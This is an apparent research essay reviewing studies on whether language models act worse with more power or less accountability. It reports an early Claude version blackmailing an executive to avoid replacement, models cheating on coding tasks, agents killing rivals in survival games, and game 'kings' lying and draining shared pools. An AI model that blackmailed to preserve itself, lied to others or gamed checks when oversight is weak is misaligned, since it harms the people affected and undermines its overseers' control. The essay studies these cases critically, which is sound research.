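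The models' effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones, on a scale that makes correlations comparable. When people had shown no significant main effect, the models showed one in 68–83% of cases. The models' effects were larger partly because models give more uniform answers than people do, which makes any difference between conditions look larger relative to the spread. Cui and colleagues found that the spread of the models' answers was roughly half that of people's, while the difference between conditions was two and a half to nearly four times as large. Most of the inflation therefore came from a stronger reaction to the condition, as one would expect of the described person. Journals also tend to publish the larger human effects, so the true gap may be wider.

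Cui and colleagues did not ask lay people for predictions, so their results can't show whether the models matched popular belief or exaggerated it. They also chose experiments in which participants read a scenario and answered questions about it, leaving out studies that observed behaviour. The human results therefore partly show how people say they would act, which is closer to a description of behaviour than to behaviour itself.

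Results also varied by topic, with GPT-4 reproducing only 42% of the main effects involving race, against 77% of the others. Cui and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models give socially acceptable answers. Their abstract also lists ethics among the topics with lower rates, but the difference they report for Claude (77% against 83%) could be chance. Small effects are a more general problem. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which tested models on published findings about the media, also found that they reproduced large effects more often than small ones. This matters here because the effects of power on behavior are often modest.

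### How closely models match the spread of human answers

SimBench combines 20 datasets of human answers, including moral dilemmas, risky choices and opinion surveys. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, used it to test 45 models on how well they predict the share of people who choose each answer. Slightly simplified, the score is:

score = 100 × (1 − distance between model and people ÷ distance between equal shares and people)

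A perfect prediction scores 100, and assigning every answer the same share scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, so current models probably do better.

The SimBench score doesn't show whether a model exaggerates, because it measures the size of the model's error but not its direction. If 80% of people choose the first of two answers, a 50/50 guess is off by 30 points. A model that predicts 90% and one that predicts 70% are both off by 10 points, a third of that error, so both score 67. SimBench also compares answers to single questions, so it doesn't measure how much those answers change when someone gains power.

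Models predicted people's opinions better than their choices between actions. On a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends, even the best models often predicted less accurately than a guess that people choose each answer equally often. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training inhibits views that conflict with its aims. That is plausible, but the same models were also poor at predicting how funny people find jokes, which is harder to explain by training against bad behaviour.

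Post-training improved predictions by up to 40 points where people mostly agree, but made them worse where people are most divided. People are probably divided on whether to cheat when nobody is looking, so an assistant may be a poor guide to what its base model learned about it. Hu and colleagues took the base models' predictions from the probabilities those models gave each answer, but asked the assistants to state percentages, so part of the difference could come from the method.

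Stating percentages is also a different task from playing a participant. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites "Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments", which Ashokkumar and colleagues published in *Nature* the same year. A model could correctly forecast that power raises cheating by 5 points and still write powerful characters who nearly all cheat. What the characters do matters more than the forecast for judging whether the model has inherited human responses.

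### Whether the model has read the study

A model might reproduce a famous experiment because it has memorised the result. Aher and colleagues say their models had almost certainly trained on descriptions of the original experiments, so they wrote a new obedience study in which the participant keeps a sleepy driver awake by briefly submerging her chamber in water. Again, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end. The model evidently didn't need Milgram's wording, but it could still recognise the plot, because the new version kept his schedule of punishments and the driver stops cooperating at the same point as his learner. Aher and colleagues also had no human results for this version, so nobody can tell whether 75 matches how people would behave.

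Many of the studies that Cui and colleagues tested had been published before the models finished training, so the models may have seen the results. However, GPT-4 could not give accurate information about the articles in preliminary tests, and each prompt contained only one condition of an experiment, so it did not show the comparison being tested. GPT-4 reproduced 75% of main effects from before 2022 and 68% of later ones, and 74% from open-access articles against 65% from paywalled ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the direction that exposure to the results would predict. Abstracts and press reports are usually free to read, so findings from paywalled articles may still have been in the training data.

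SimBench draws on public data, so models may have seen this data in training too. Hu and colleagues argue that asking a model for the distribution of a group's answers largely avoids the problem. This helps against memorised individual answers, but a model may have read a published table of the percentages.

Findings that later failed to replicate offer another test, because the published claim disagrees with the better human evidence. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) took 14 studies that the large Many Labs 2 project had repeated with people. Nine had replicated and five had not. They ran three small open models at four levels of randomness, and in nine of the twelve runs the model reproduced none of the failed findings for which it gave usable answers. GPT-4o reproduced at least one failed finding at every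 level of randomness tried.

So the small models were mostly not just repeating published claims. But in nine runs, largely the same ones, they also missed at least half of the findings that had held up, so they may have been insensitive to the experiments. Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, so the models' training text could also have included reports of the failed replications.

Saynova and colleagues also show why comparisons of effects should use plain differences, such as percentage points. The models' answers hardly varied at low randomness, so effect sizes that divide by the spread of those answers reached 21.6. No effect in the human project, including those from the original studies, was larger than 2.0.

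A stronger test for power would alter a study so that memory of the original and an understanding of the situation predict different results. Suppose that in the original, the experimenter makes some participants "managers", who set other people's pay and then cheat more. In one version, researchers could change the setting and job titles but keep the control over pay. The effect should persist in people, and if it disappears in the model, the model was probably relying on the familiar details. In another version, they could keep the title of manager but remove the control. If the effect disappears in people but not in the model, the model is responding to the label or to the remembered result. Researchers would have to test new human participants on each version and keep the results offline until they had tested the model.

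A model that remembers a study would still be learning from text, much as the models that read about Pangolin learned to answer in German. If a model has read that managers cheat, it might portray managers who cheat. But if the tendency appears only in scenes that resemble a psychology experiment, it is less worrying in an assistant that gains control of a company's accounts.

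## Which parts of the human response need a body and a rank

A model could learn from text that power changes people without acquiring whatever causes the change in them. People have hormones, children and a place in a hierarchy, and a language model has none of these. If the human response to weakened constraints depends on them, a model might describe the response very well without ever showing it.

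### The evolutionary argument

By 2008, writers on AI safety were already making this objection in evolutionary terms. Among our ancestors, a leader who took more mates, and more meat for his children, would have left more descendants than one who took an equal share. But nobody becomes a leader by promising to do this, and people are not very good liars, so evolution would have favoured challengers who sincerely thought the old leader was unjust. After replacing him, they would find that they enjoyed power and that their own families seemed to deserve more.

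The challenger doesn't plan any of this. He has a disposition that does nothing until he gains power, so he can't see it in himself beforehand. This would explain why well-meaning revolutionaries sometimes come to resemble the rulers they overthrew.

If this is right, corruption by power is a specific adaptation, and an artificial mind has no ancestors to inherit it from. It might still seek power as a means, because control over resources helps with almost any goal. But gaining power would not change its goals, and it would have no reason to enjoy ruling others or to start believing that it deserved more than they did.

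The evolutionary argument has weaknesses even as an account of people. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian, which would have limited how much a leader could take, and a story about selection can be plausible without having been tested. The argument was also about an AI whose makers design its code. A language model learns from the writing of people who have the disposition, so it might acquire the behaviour without evolving it.

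### Hormones, character and rank

If power corrupts people mainly through hormones, it should corrupt those with high testosterone and have little effect on those with low testosterone. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, reports two experiments with real money on business students in Switzerland.

In the first experiment, 162 students became leaders at random, each with either one or three followers. The leader alone decided how to divide the money, and everyone played anonymously. With one follower, the default was 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower. The leader could instead take another 50 points, which cost the follower 60 and left the group poorer overall. Some leaders could also choose an option that gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180.

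A leader with one follower and no extra option had an estimated 39% chance of choosing selfishly. This rose to 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option and 78% with both.

Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment had 168 leaders and 15 rounds, and they measured testosterone from saliva beforehand. Before appointing leaders, they asked everyone what a responsible leader would do and announced the result. Only about 3% had picked the selfish option. They then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers after the fifth round and let them choose the very selfish option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness in the poll, 19% of those given extra power never chose selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of the others.

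Power increased selfishness more in leaders with high testosterone. On the statistical model's scale, the effect of power was 1.91 for leaders whose testosterone was one standard deviation above average and 0.81 for those one standard deviation below. So testosterone seems to amplify the effect, but leaders with low testosterone still became more selfish.

This sample is small for detecting whether one factor changes the effect of another. Bendahan and colleagues measured testosterone rather than altering it, so something correlated with it could be responsible. People with low testosterone still have bodies, so the result can't show what would happen in something without one. Mead (2018) suggested that narcissism, and entitlement in particular, links power to corruption, and predicted that power would increase it most in people with high testosterone. It is easier to imagine a fictional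 character or an assistant having a sense of entitlement than having a hormone.

Studies disagree about whether character changes how people respond to power. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish decisions at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them once they gained power. They cite a study by DeCelles and colleagues (2012) in which power made people more likely to act in their own interest if they had a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves. Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in *Interpersonal Power*, cite the same work when they call the effects of power paradoxical. Power usually makes people feel entitled, but it also gives them more freedom to express themselves, and its consequences aren't always bad.

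This disagreement may matter more for an assistant than the hormone result does. If moral identity decides how people respond to power, then much depends on the character that post-training produces, which developers have some control over. The honesty result is less encouraging because it suggests that someone who is honest with little power, and sincere about how a leader should behave, can still change as much as anyone else after gaining power.

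Rank has a separate effect. In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) varied power and status independently. According to Vice, students were either high-status "Idea Producers" or low-status "Workers", and chose tasks for a partner from a list of ten. Those with power but low status chose more demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog. Fast and colleagues had predicted this because low status is unpleasant and power frees people to act on how they feel.

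An assistant's position somewhat resembles that of the familiar petty official who makes everyone wait, since it serves everyone and may control access to something they need. But if the official's cruelty comes from resentment, a model that resents nothing has no reason to imitate it except that people in text behave this way. The students also gained nothing obvious by humiliating a partner, so if a model did the same, its behaviour would be hard to explain as calculation.

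### Three changes that power can make

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) proposes that power brings rewards and freedom, which encourage people to pursue what they want, while lack of power brings threats, punishment and social constraint, which encourage them to hold back. The large meta-analysis of power described above later supported this theory.

That account contains three changes that are worth separating. Power can change people's motives, so that they care more about rewards or enjoy controlling others. It can weaken inhibition, such as guilt, sympathy or nervousness about breaking a rule. And it can lower the expected cost of misconduct, because fewer people are in a position to punish it. If we add inhibition to the earlier comparison of gains and penalties, a person misbehaves when

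G > I + p × C

where G is what the gain is worth to them, I is the strength of their inhibition and p × C is the expected penalty, as before. Changed motives raise G, weakened inhibition lowers I, and a lower expected cost means that p × C is smaller.

A system can respond to a lower expected penalty without having a body or a rank. Suppose a program that writes reports saves two minutes by guessing a figure instead of looking it up, but loses six minutes whenever a reviewer catches a guess. If the reviewer checks half the figures, the average loss per guess is three minutes, which is more than the program saves. If the reviewer checks only one in ten, the average loss falls to 0.6 minutes, and guessing saves time overall. A program that only minimised time would then start guessing, even if it had no hormones or rank and had not been trained on human text.

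Even if the evolutionary argument is entirely correct, it doesn't rule out misconduct that comes from calculation. But misconduct with that origin isn't evidence that models inherited a human response.

The Swiss experiments help to isolate the other two changes. The leaders were anonymous and their followers couldn't retaliate, so p × C was close to zero for everyone, and power can't have worked by reducing the risk of punishment. Bendahan and colleagues think it affected I. In their model, a leader feels psychological discomfort when taking more than the social norm allows, and that discomfort falls as power increases.

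I think at least part of the effect could have arisen without the leaders changing as people. The extra option tripled what a leader could gain by being selfish, so leaders may have faced a larger temptation. Adding followers also spread the same 60-point loss across more people. With three followers, each lost 20 points instead of 60, which may have felt less cruel to the leader.

The second experiment gives this some support. The estimated chance that a leader with extra power chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when the followers were added, an increase that was not quite statistically significant, and then to 39% when the very selfish option was added. In the first experiment, however, extra followers mattered as much as the extra option.

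### Copying a pattern without its cause

A model can write convincing slurred speech for a drunk character if it has learned how drunk people talk. It doesn't need the chemistry that makes them talk that way. An obvious reply to the evolutionary argument is that corruption by power works the same way. Evolution may explain why people respond to power as they do, but a model only has to learn the pattern of their responses to predict them.

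Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) argues that a system that predicts human writing benefits from linking situations to emotions and emotions to behaviour. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a guilty character makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. An assistant may fall back on these links where post-training gives no guidance, much as the persona selection model would suggest.

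A good counter-reply is that a response copied without the drive behind it may not extend to unfamiliar situations. People who enjoy power can enjoy it in forms their ancestors never encountered, such as moderating a web forum, because they bring the drive with them. A model with only a learned association may need the situation to resemble something in its training text, so it may have nothing to copy when it gains the authority to approve other programs' requests for memory.

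A model's copy of the human response may also be easier to overwrite. A person who enjoys power is rewarded each time they use it, which helps keep the habit going. An association learned from text has nothing to renew it, so training on different examples might replace it fairly quickly.

I find both points plausible, but neither is certain. Text is full of clerks, guards and gatekeepers, and a model might treat a request for memory much as a clerk treats an applicant. The model that turned murderous when told the year was 1984 had also generalised beyond anything in its additional training. Training by reward could also supply the missing drive, because it strengthens any misconduct that earns reward, including misconduct the model copied from people.

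If a copied response is shallow, slightly rewording the description of the situation should stop it, and post-training should remove it easily. If something in the model works more like a drive, the response should persist when the wording changes and appear in other situations that involve the same need.

### What emotion representations do to misconduct

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence so far on whether a model can use a human-like emotional response without a body. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

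These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the stated dose rises to life-threatening levels and the rest of the prompt stays the same, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested the effect of steering, or artificially strengthening or weakening individual vectors, in a honeypot evaluation. The model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and reads that the company is about to replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios.

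Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that blackmail rose to 72% when the model was steered toward "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0% with the opposite steering. The same vectors affected cheating on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation.

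Two other results bear more directly on the three-part split. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, which is roughly what a fall in I would look like, even though the model has no body. A moderate increase in the "angry" vector led to more blackmail, but a large one made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. An angry person might do that, unlike a calculating blackmailer. However, strong steering can also disrupt a model's reasoning generally, so this may have been confusion rather than anything like rage.

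Anthropic reports that the model inherits its emotion vectors from pretraining and that post-training shapes when they activate. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less so. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the patterns for the current speaker's emotions overlap with those from stories about other people. These findings suggest that the Assistant reuses what the model learned about characters. They don't show which human documents are responsible, and Claude wrote the stories used to define the vectors.

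The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that any of this amounts to emotion. When a person becomes afraid, their attention narrows, their decisions speed up and their body prepares to act, and these changes last long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour. They argue that Claude's representations change what it writes without reorganising how it processes information or shifting what it is motivated to do. This is close to the counter-reply, since it would mean that Claude has a concept of desperation that affects its output, but no drive.

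Anthropic found that Claude's emotion vectors are mostly "local", meaning they follow whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to produce. If Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions for a while and may then return to Claude's own. A pattern that shifts like this is unlikely to be a lasting taste for power.

But Goldenberg and Gross's case is weaker on motivation. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model pairs of tasks from a list of 64 and steered it toward positive emotions while it read one of the options. This made it more likely to choose that option, which looks at least somewhat like a change in motive. Goldenberg and Gross also argue that nothing in the model corresponds to narrowing attention, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. Within that structure, however, the weight the model gives to each earlier word depends on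 the text, and they don't measure whether "desperate" changes those weights. A blackmail threat poses the same problem for the executive who receives it whether or not the model meets a psychologist's definition of desperation.

The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone in these scenarios, so something that changed since the earlier version greatly reduced the behaviour. This fits the idea that copied responses are easy to train away. It could also mean that "desperate" now activates less often, or leads to blackmail less often when it does, and either change might not carry over to a very different situation.

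The larger problem for inheritance is that these experiments test responses to pressure. The model faces replacement, a deadline or a test it can't pass, whereas a powerful person usually faces fewer threats than other people. Keltner and colleagues associate power with positive feelings and weaker inhibition. The steering results suggest these could have opposite effects, since more "calm" reduced blackmail and less "nervous" increased it. An assistant that gained power and responded like a person might become both calmer and less nervous, and the published rates don't show which effect would be stronger.

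### Agents that can starve

Survival is among the most biological motives, so it is a good test of whether a model can act as if it had a bodily drive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put models in charge of simulated creatures on a grid. Moving and waiting use up energy, and a creature that runs out dies. Creatures can also share energy with their neighbours or kill them and take theirs. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

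In the harshest version, two creatures start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami ran this with eight models, and again after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the instructions. In a separate test, they told a creature to fetch treasure and warned it that the only route crossed a poisoned area that would soon kill it.

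| Model | Attacked, default instructions | Attacked, "game" sentence added | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |

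The models that attacked sometimes gave a reason first. In one trial, the attacker reasoned that taking the other creature's energy might be the only way to survive, and sent its victim an apology. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models learn it in pretraining.

The samples are tiny. Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but the percentages and the spreads they report for sharing both fit six per condition. That would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six default trials and one of six game trials. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 8% of the time. They also describe the sentence's effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reverse of what their figures show.

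If the drop for GPT-4o is real, it can support either side. Masumori and Ikegami take it as a sign of a genuine survival instinct. They argue that a model that was only playing a game would have attacked at least as often after being told it was in one. A person with a real fear of starving would also relax on hearing that the hunger was pretend. But we should equally expect the drop from a shallow copy. The default instructions read like the start of a survival story, in which desperate characters kill, and the added sentence turns it into a different kind of story. The prompt also included an instruction for each creature to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which encourages the model to write a character who has them.

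The poison test is more informative because a survival drive should show up in both tests, and it mostly doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials to stay alive, yet walked into the poison every time it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked but refused the poison in two thirds of its trials. Only GPT-4o put its own survival first in both tests, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in neither. GPT-4o-mini's result means little here because it followed the instruction only half the time when the route was safe. This pattern looks more like separate habits than a single drive, and it suggests that a plain instruction can be enough to override such a habit.

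Masumori and Ikegami also say that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, did. Differences in how the companies trained their assistants are a more likely explanation. All eight models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't separate its effects from what the models learned from human text. All eight are also well behind current models.

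Sharing is also a human response to scarcity. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of its default trials, although this brought its own death closer. Human writing describes many people who share their last food as well as people who kill for it, so training on human text doesn't by itself determine which an assistant will do.

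## Testing whether models act worse with more power or less accountability

The claim about inheritance mainly concerns models that have more control or fewer people to answer to, rather than models under pressure from hunger, deadlines or the threat of replacement. Several researchers have tested this more directly, mostly with games in which a few AI agents share money.

### How to set up a fair test

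To test whether accountability affects a model's behavior, a researcher could have the model divide a bonus fund among several agents, including itself, once with an auditor who reads its decisions and once without. The researcher would then compare how much the model keeps in each version. A model that keeps half the fund both times may be greedy, but the auditor made no difference to how much it kept.

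It is difficult to change a model's power or accountability while keeping everything else the same. If the auditor can impose fines, removing the auditor also lowers the expected penalty, so a calculation of risk and reward could by itself explain worse behavior. The researcher could instead use an auditor who can see but not punish, or measure misconduct that gains the model nothing. Power causes a similar problem when it also brings a larger temptation, as it did for the Swiss leaders. One solution is to give the model power in one part of the task and measure its conduct in another. For example, the model might set other agents' pay and then report its own score on an unrelated quiz.

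The wording has to stay the same too, because small changes can have large effects. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked models to divide a sum with another person and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the request said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". They used ten neutral versions of the request and ran each ten times, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrasing.

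People should then play the same game for the same number of rounds, to show whether the model responds as they do. The researcher should also repeat the test across models, with enough runs to detect a difference. If losing the auditor raised cheating from 5% to 10%, the researcher would need about 435 runs with the auditor and 435 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With five runs of each, the difference would be statistically significant only if the model cheated in at least four more runs of one version than of the other.

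None of the studies below meets all these conditions.

### Kings, bosses and a shared pool

The closest is a game that Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted from an experiment with 280 people by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011). Four agents, all copies of the same model, share a pool of $120. In each round an agent can normally take up to $30. Whatever the agents leave then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool disappears if less than $12 remains. The game lasts up to twelve rounds, and in each round an agent earns

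earnings = amount it takes ÷ 3 + amount left by everyone ÷ 4

Money that an agent takes benefits only that agent, while money left in the pool pays all four. The pool refills completely if the agents take no more than $60 in total, an average of $15 each.

Borah ran four versions of the game with eleven models, five times each.

| Version | What the fourth agent can do | Groups that lasted twelve rounds |
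|---|---|---|
| Citizens | The same as the others | 52 of 55 |
| Boss | Moves last, after seeing what the others took, with the same $30 limit | 36 of 55 |
| King | Moves last and can take everything that is left | 15 of 55 |
| King who makes announcements | Also tells the others how large the pool is, truthfully or not | 7 of 55 |

Survival fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie, compared with each model's result for equal citizens.

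Borah set the models to choose the most probable next word every time, so runs of the same model were often almost identical, and it is safer to count the 55 groups as eleven results. The effect of the last step in the table is also uncertain. In a statistical analysis of six of the models, a boss shortened the game by 3.2 rounds and a king by 6.9, but letting the king lie shortened it by only another 0.7, which could be chance.

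Survival is also a poor measure of whether power changes conduct. An agent that always takes as much as it can would take $30 as a citizen and perhaps $75 as a king, so it would do far more damage with power even though its behaviour had not changed. The king isn't always at fault, either. o4-mini's peasants took more than their sustainable share every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash's peasants did the same, but its king took little enough to compensate, and all five groups survived.

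Comparing the boss with the citizens is a better test of whether position itself changes behavior, because both have the same $30 limit. Borah counted how often agents took more than an equal share of what the pool could sustain. In all eleven models, bosses did this more often than citizens. The increase was small for GPT-4o (from 6.7% of moves to 8.3%) but very large for GPT-5 (from 8.3% to 100%).

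But a boss also has a selfish reason to take more. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round while its workers took about $9 each. That left $63, enough to refill the pool, and all five groups lasted twelve rounds. The boss earned $25.75 a round and each worker earned $18.75, whereas equal shares of $15 would have earned everyone $20. This is unfair to the workers, but a patient, selfish player would do the same after seeing that the others were taking less than the pool could sustain.

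### What a calculating king would do

Suppose the peasants take $60 between them, and the king then decides how much of the other $60 to take. If he takes it all, he earns $60 ÷ 3 = $20. If he leaves it, he earns $60 ÷ 4 = $15. Taking it all earns him only $5 more and costs each of the three peasants $15.

Taking everything also ends the game. If the king leaves the $60, it doubles to $120, and he can earn another $15 in the next round. If the peasants keep taking the same amount, showing restraint in all twelve rounds earns him 12 × $15 = $180. He can earn 11 × $15 + $20 = $185 by showing restraint for eleven rounds and taking everything in the last, when there are no later rounds to lose.

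A king who calculates well waits until the last round to take a large amount, and GPT-4o did roughly this when it played the king. It took around $20 a round for eleven rounds and about $75 in the twelfth, explaining that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month. Its peasants reasoned the same way about the last round. This pattern is better explained by calculation than by inherited human responses, and it doesn't require power. With equal citizens, the groups of Llama-3.3-70B, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash earned exactly $920 in every run. Four citizens earn that total if they take $15 each for eleven rounds and the full $30 each in the last, so these models probably also took more in the last round as ordinary citizens.

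A king who empties the pool in the first round has usually miscalculated, but doing so makes sense if the peasants take $30 each and leave only $30. The king can take that money and earn $10, or leave it and earn $7.50. If he leaves it, the pool will grow to $60, but the peasants could empty it before his next turn. This seems to describe o4-mini, whose peasants expected the king to take whatever they left, and whose kings took $28.80 on average in the first round.

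Other kings took all or most of the pool even when the peasants had left plenty. Gemma-3-27B's peasants never took more than $15 each, so at least $75 was left for the king, which took everything in the first round of every run. In one run with GPT-4o-mini, the peasants left $78. The king calculated what several choices would earn that month and took $72, which earned it $25.50. If it had taken $18, it would have earned $21 and the pool would have refilled. The instructions Borah prints don't mention that a pool below $12 disappears, so the king may have chosen as if the remaining $6 would grow. Taking $72 would have been a poor choice even if the $6 had grown.

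GPT-4o-mini had the necessary knowledge. In a separate test, all six models that Borah examined correctly answered at least 92% of questions about whether restraint would earn more over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-27B also planned ahead well enough as citizens to keep the pool going for twelve rounds, though they failed to plan ahead in the other role.

This result fits inheritance best. Keltner and colleagues theorize that power makes people pursue rewards with less inhibition, and a person who stopped thinking about next month after becoming king would fit that theory. A habit learned from reward during training could also explain the result. Borah tested only finished assistants, and separating these two explanations would require comparing models across training stages. The kings also received different instructions, which might explain the result more simply.

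### How much the wording did

Borah tested whether the word "king" was responsible for the results by repeating the game with the king renamed "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed almost immediately in all five runs, and GPT-4o's still lasted twelve rounds in all five. On average, GPT-4o's leader took 30.0% of the remaining pool each round, compared with 29.7% when called a king.

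This makes it unlikely that either model was just acting out stories about kings. However, Borah chose the two models because they were at opposite extremes. GPT-4o-mini's king was already taking about 96% of what was left, so the label could not have raised that share by much. The other nine models might have reacted to the label more strongly.

The instructions also differed in more than their labels. Those for citizens, workers and peasants describe the pool as something "that all members of your society depend on". Those for bosses and kings leave that out, and kings read that they have "the sovereign right" to take any amount. Borah doesn't mention removing this phrase along with the labels. Bosses and kings are also told exactly how much money is available to them, so they can easily work out the current month's earnings, whereas citizens have to guess what the others will take. Giving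 every agent the same description of the pool would show how much of the change in behaviour came from the change in power.

The wording is a particular problem for the version with announcements, because the instructions said that the pool size the king announced did not need to match the true one. Kings played by six models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Some of these lies made little sense as exploitation. GPT-4o-mini's king claimed that the pool was larger than it was, which could only encourage the peasants to take more. In one run, o3's king understated the pool and then took nothing.

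The models' explanations don't establish what motivated them. Two people read samples of the agents' reasoning and labelled each as cooperative or self-interested. GPT-5's reasoning was labelled cooperative in 80% of samples when it played the boss, 25% when it played the king and none when it played a king who could make announcements. Each of these figures comes from about ten samples. When Llama-3.3-70B played the king, its reasoning was labelled cooperative in 57% of samples and often mentioned conservation, but the model took $60 in the first round.

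### Comparing the kings with people

Borah compares the models' choices in the first round of the king's game with those of 19 human kings, who took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o's kings came closest to that average, taking $17.40. Kings played by o3 took $12.60, while Llama-3.3-70B's took $60.00 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60.

Although the two amounts are similar, the human kings and GPT-4o faced different problems. The people played only once, so a human king would have earned most by taking everything. When he left money in the pool, he gave up a little for the sake of strangers. GPT-4o's king could plan for eleven more rounds, so leaving money was in its own interest.

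The last round is a closer match because the model, like the people, then has no later rounds to protect. GPT-4o's king took about $75 in that round, around four times what the human kings took. The comparison is imperfect because the model had eleven rounds of history behind it and the people had none. Still, it suggests that GPT-4o's king held back in the earlier rounds mainly because restraint earned it more money. The kings that took everything at once had later rounds to protect, and so a better reason than the people to hold back, yet they took far more.

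Borah also reports that the human peasants left only $13.41 for the king. This can't be right, because three peasants can take at most $90 of the $120, which leaves at least $30. So we can't tell from these figures what fraction of the available money the human kings took.

The original experiment contains a better test that Borah left out. Cox, Ostrom and Walker also ran the king's game with money that began as each player's own. Players chose how much to put into the common fund, and the king could then take from it. The possible earnings were identical, but human kings took only $0.63 on average, compared with $18.16 in the other version. A calculating agent would ignore who owned the money first, because that doesn't affect its earnings. A model that had learned how people treat other people's property might take less when the money began as the players' own, as the human kings did. Borah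 omitted these versions partly because standard theories predict the same behaviour in both, but that is why they would help separate inheritance from calculation.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, show that models can resemble people in aggregate while responding differently to their partners. They gave 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents a task that 764 people had already done. Partners each chose how far to venture into dangerous territory for a reward, and the pair ended up halfway between their two choices. The agents moved toward their partners' preferences, as people did. But people adjusted more when they were further apart, and responded when their partner had just moved toward them. The agents barely reacted to the distance and showed no detectable response to their partner's last move. The bolder partner conceded more among people, while the more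 cautious partner did among agents. Averages alone would have hidden these differences, so a test of power should also compare how people and models react from one round to the next.

Models can also be more generous than people when they have complete power. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the split. People give away about 28% on average, according to a review that Einwiller and colleagues cite. Most of the eight models Einwiller and colleagues tested usually split the money equally, and tended to give away more than half when they didn't. Qwen 2.5 was more often selfish.

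This counts against the idea that models turn selfish whenever nobody can stop them. However, the dictator game is a famous test of fairness, and an equal split is the obvious safe answer. Einwiller and colleagues measured only how much models from 2025 or earlier gave when they had power, and had no matching version in which the other player could refuse. Borah's kings had an earnings formula and often took nearly everything, so what a model does with power may depend a good deal on whether the situation looks like a moral question or a calculation.

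### A manager who can punish

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested accountability in a different game. Five agents receive 20 tokens each per round and decide how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% and is then divided equally. An agent that contributes all 20 tokens gets back only 20 × 1.6 ÷ 5 = 6.4 from its own contribution, so it loses 13.6 by contributing, although everyone is better off if all contribute than if nobody does. In most versions, one agent is also a manager who sees every contribution and can reward or punish the others. Each token the manager spends on punishment takes three from the target, so spending five takes 15, slightly more than the agent saves by contributing nothing.

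Seyedin and colleagues' most quoted result is that Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of cases without a manager but in 100% once a manager could punish it. In that comparison, however, only the agents with a manager could talk to each other. When Grok agents could talk but had no manager, they contributed in 95% of cases, so most of the improvement seems to have come from talking.

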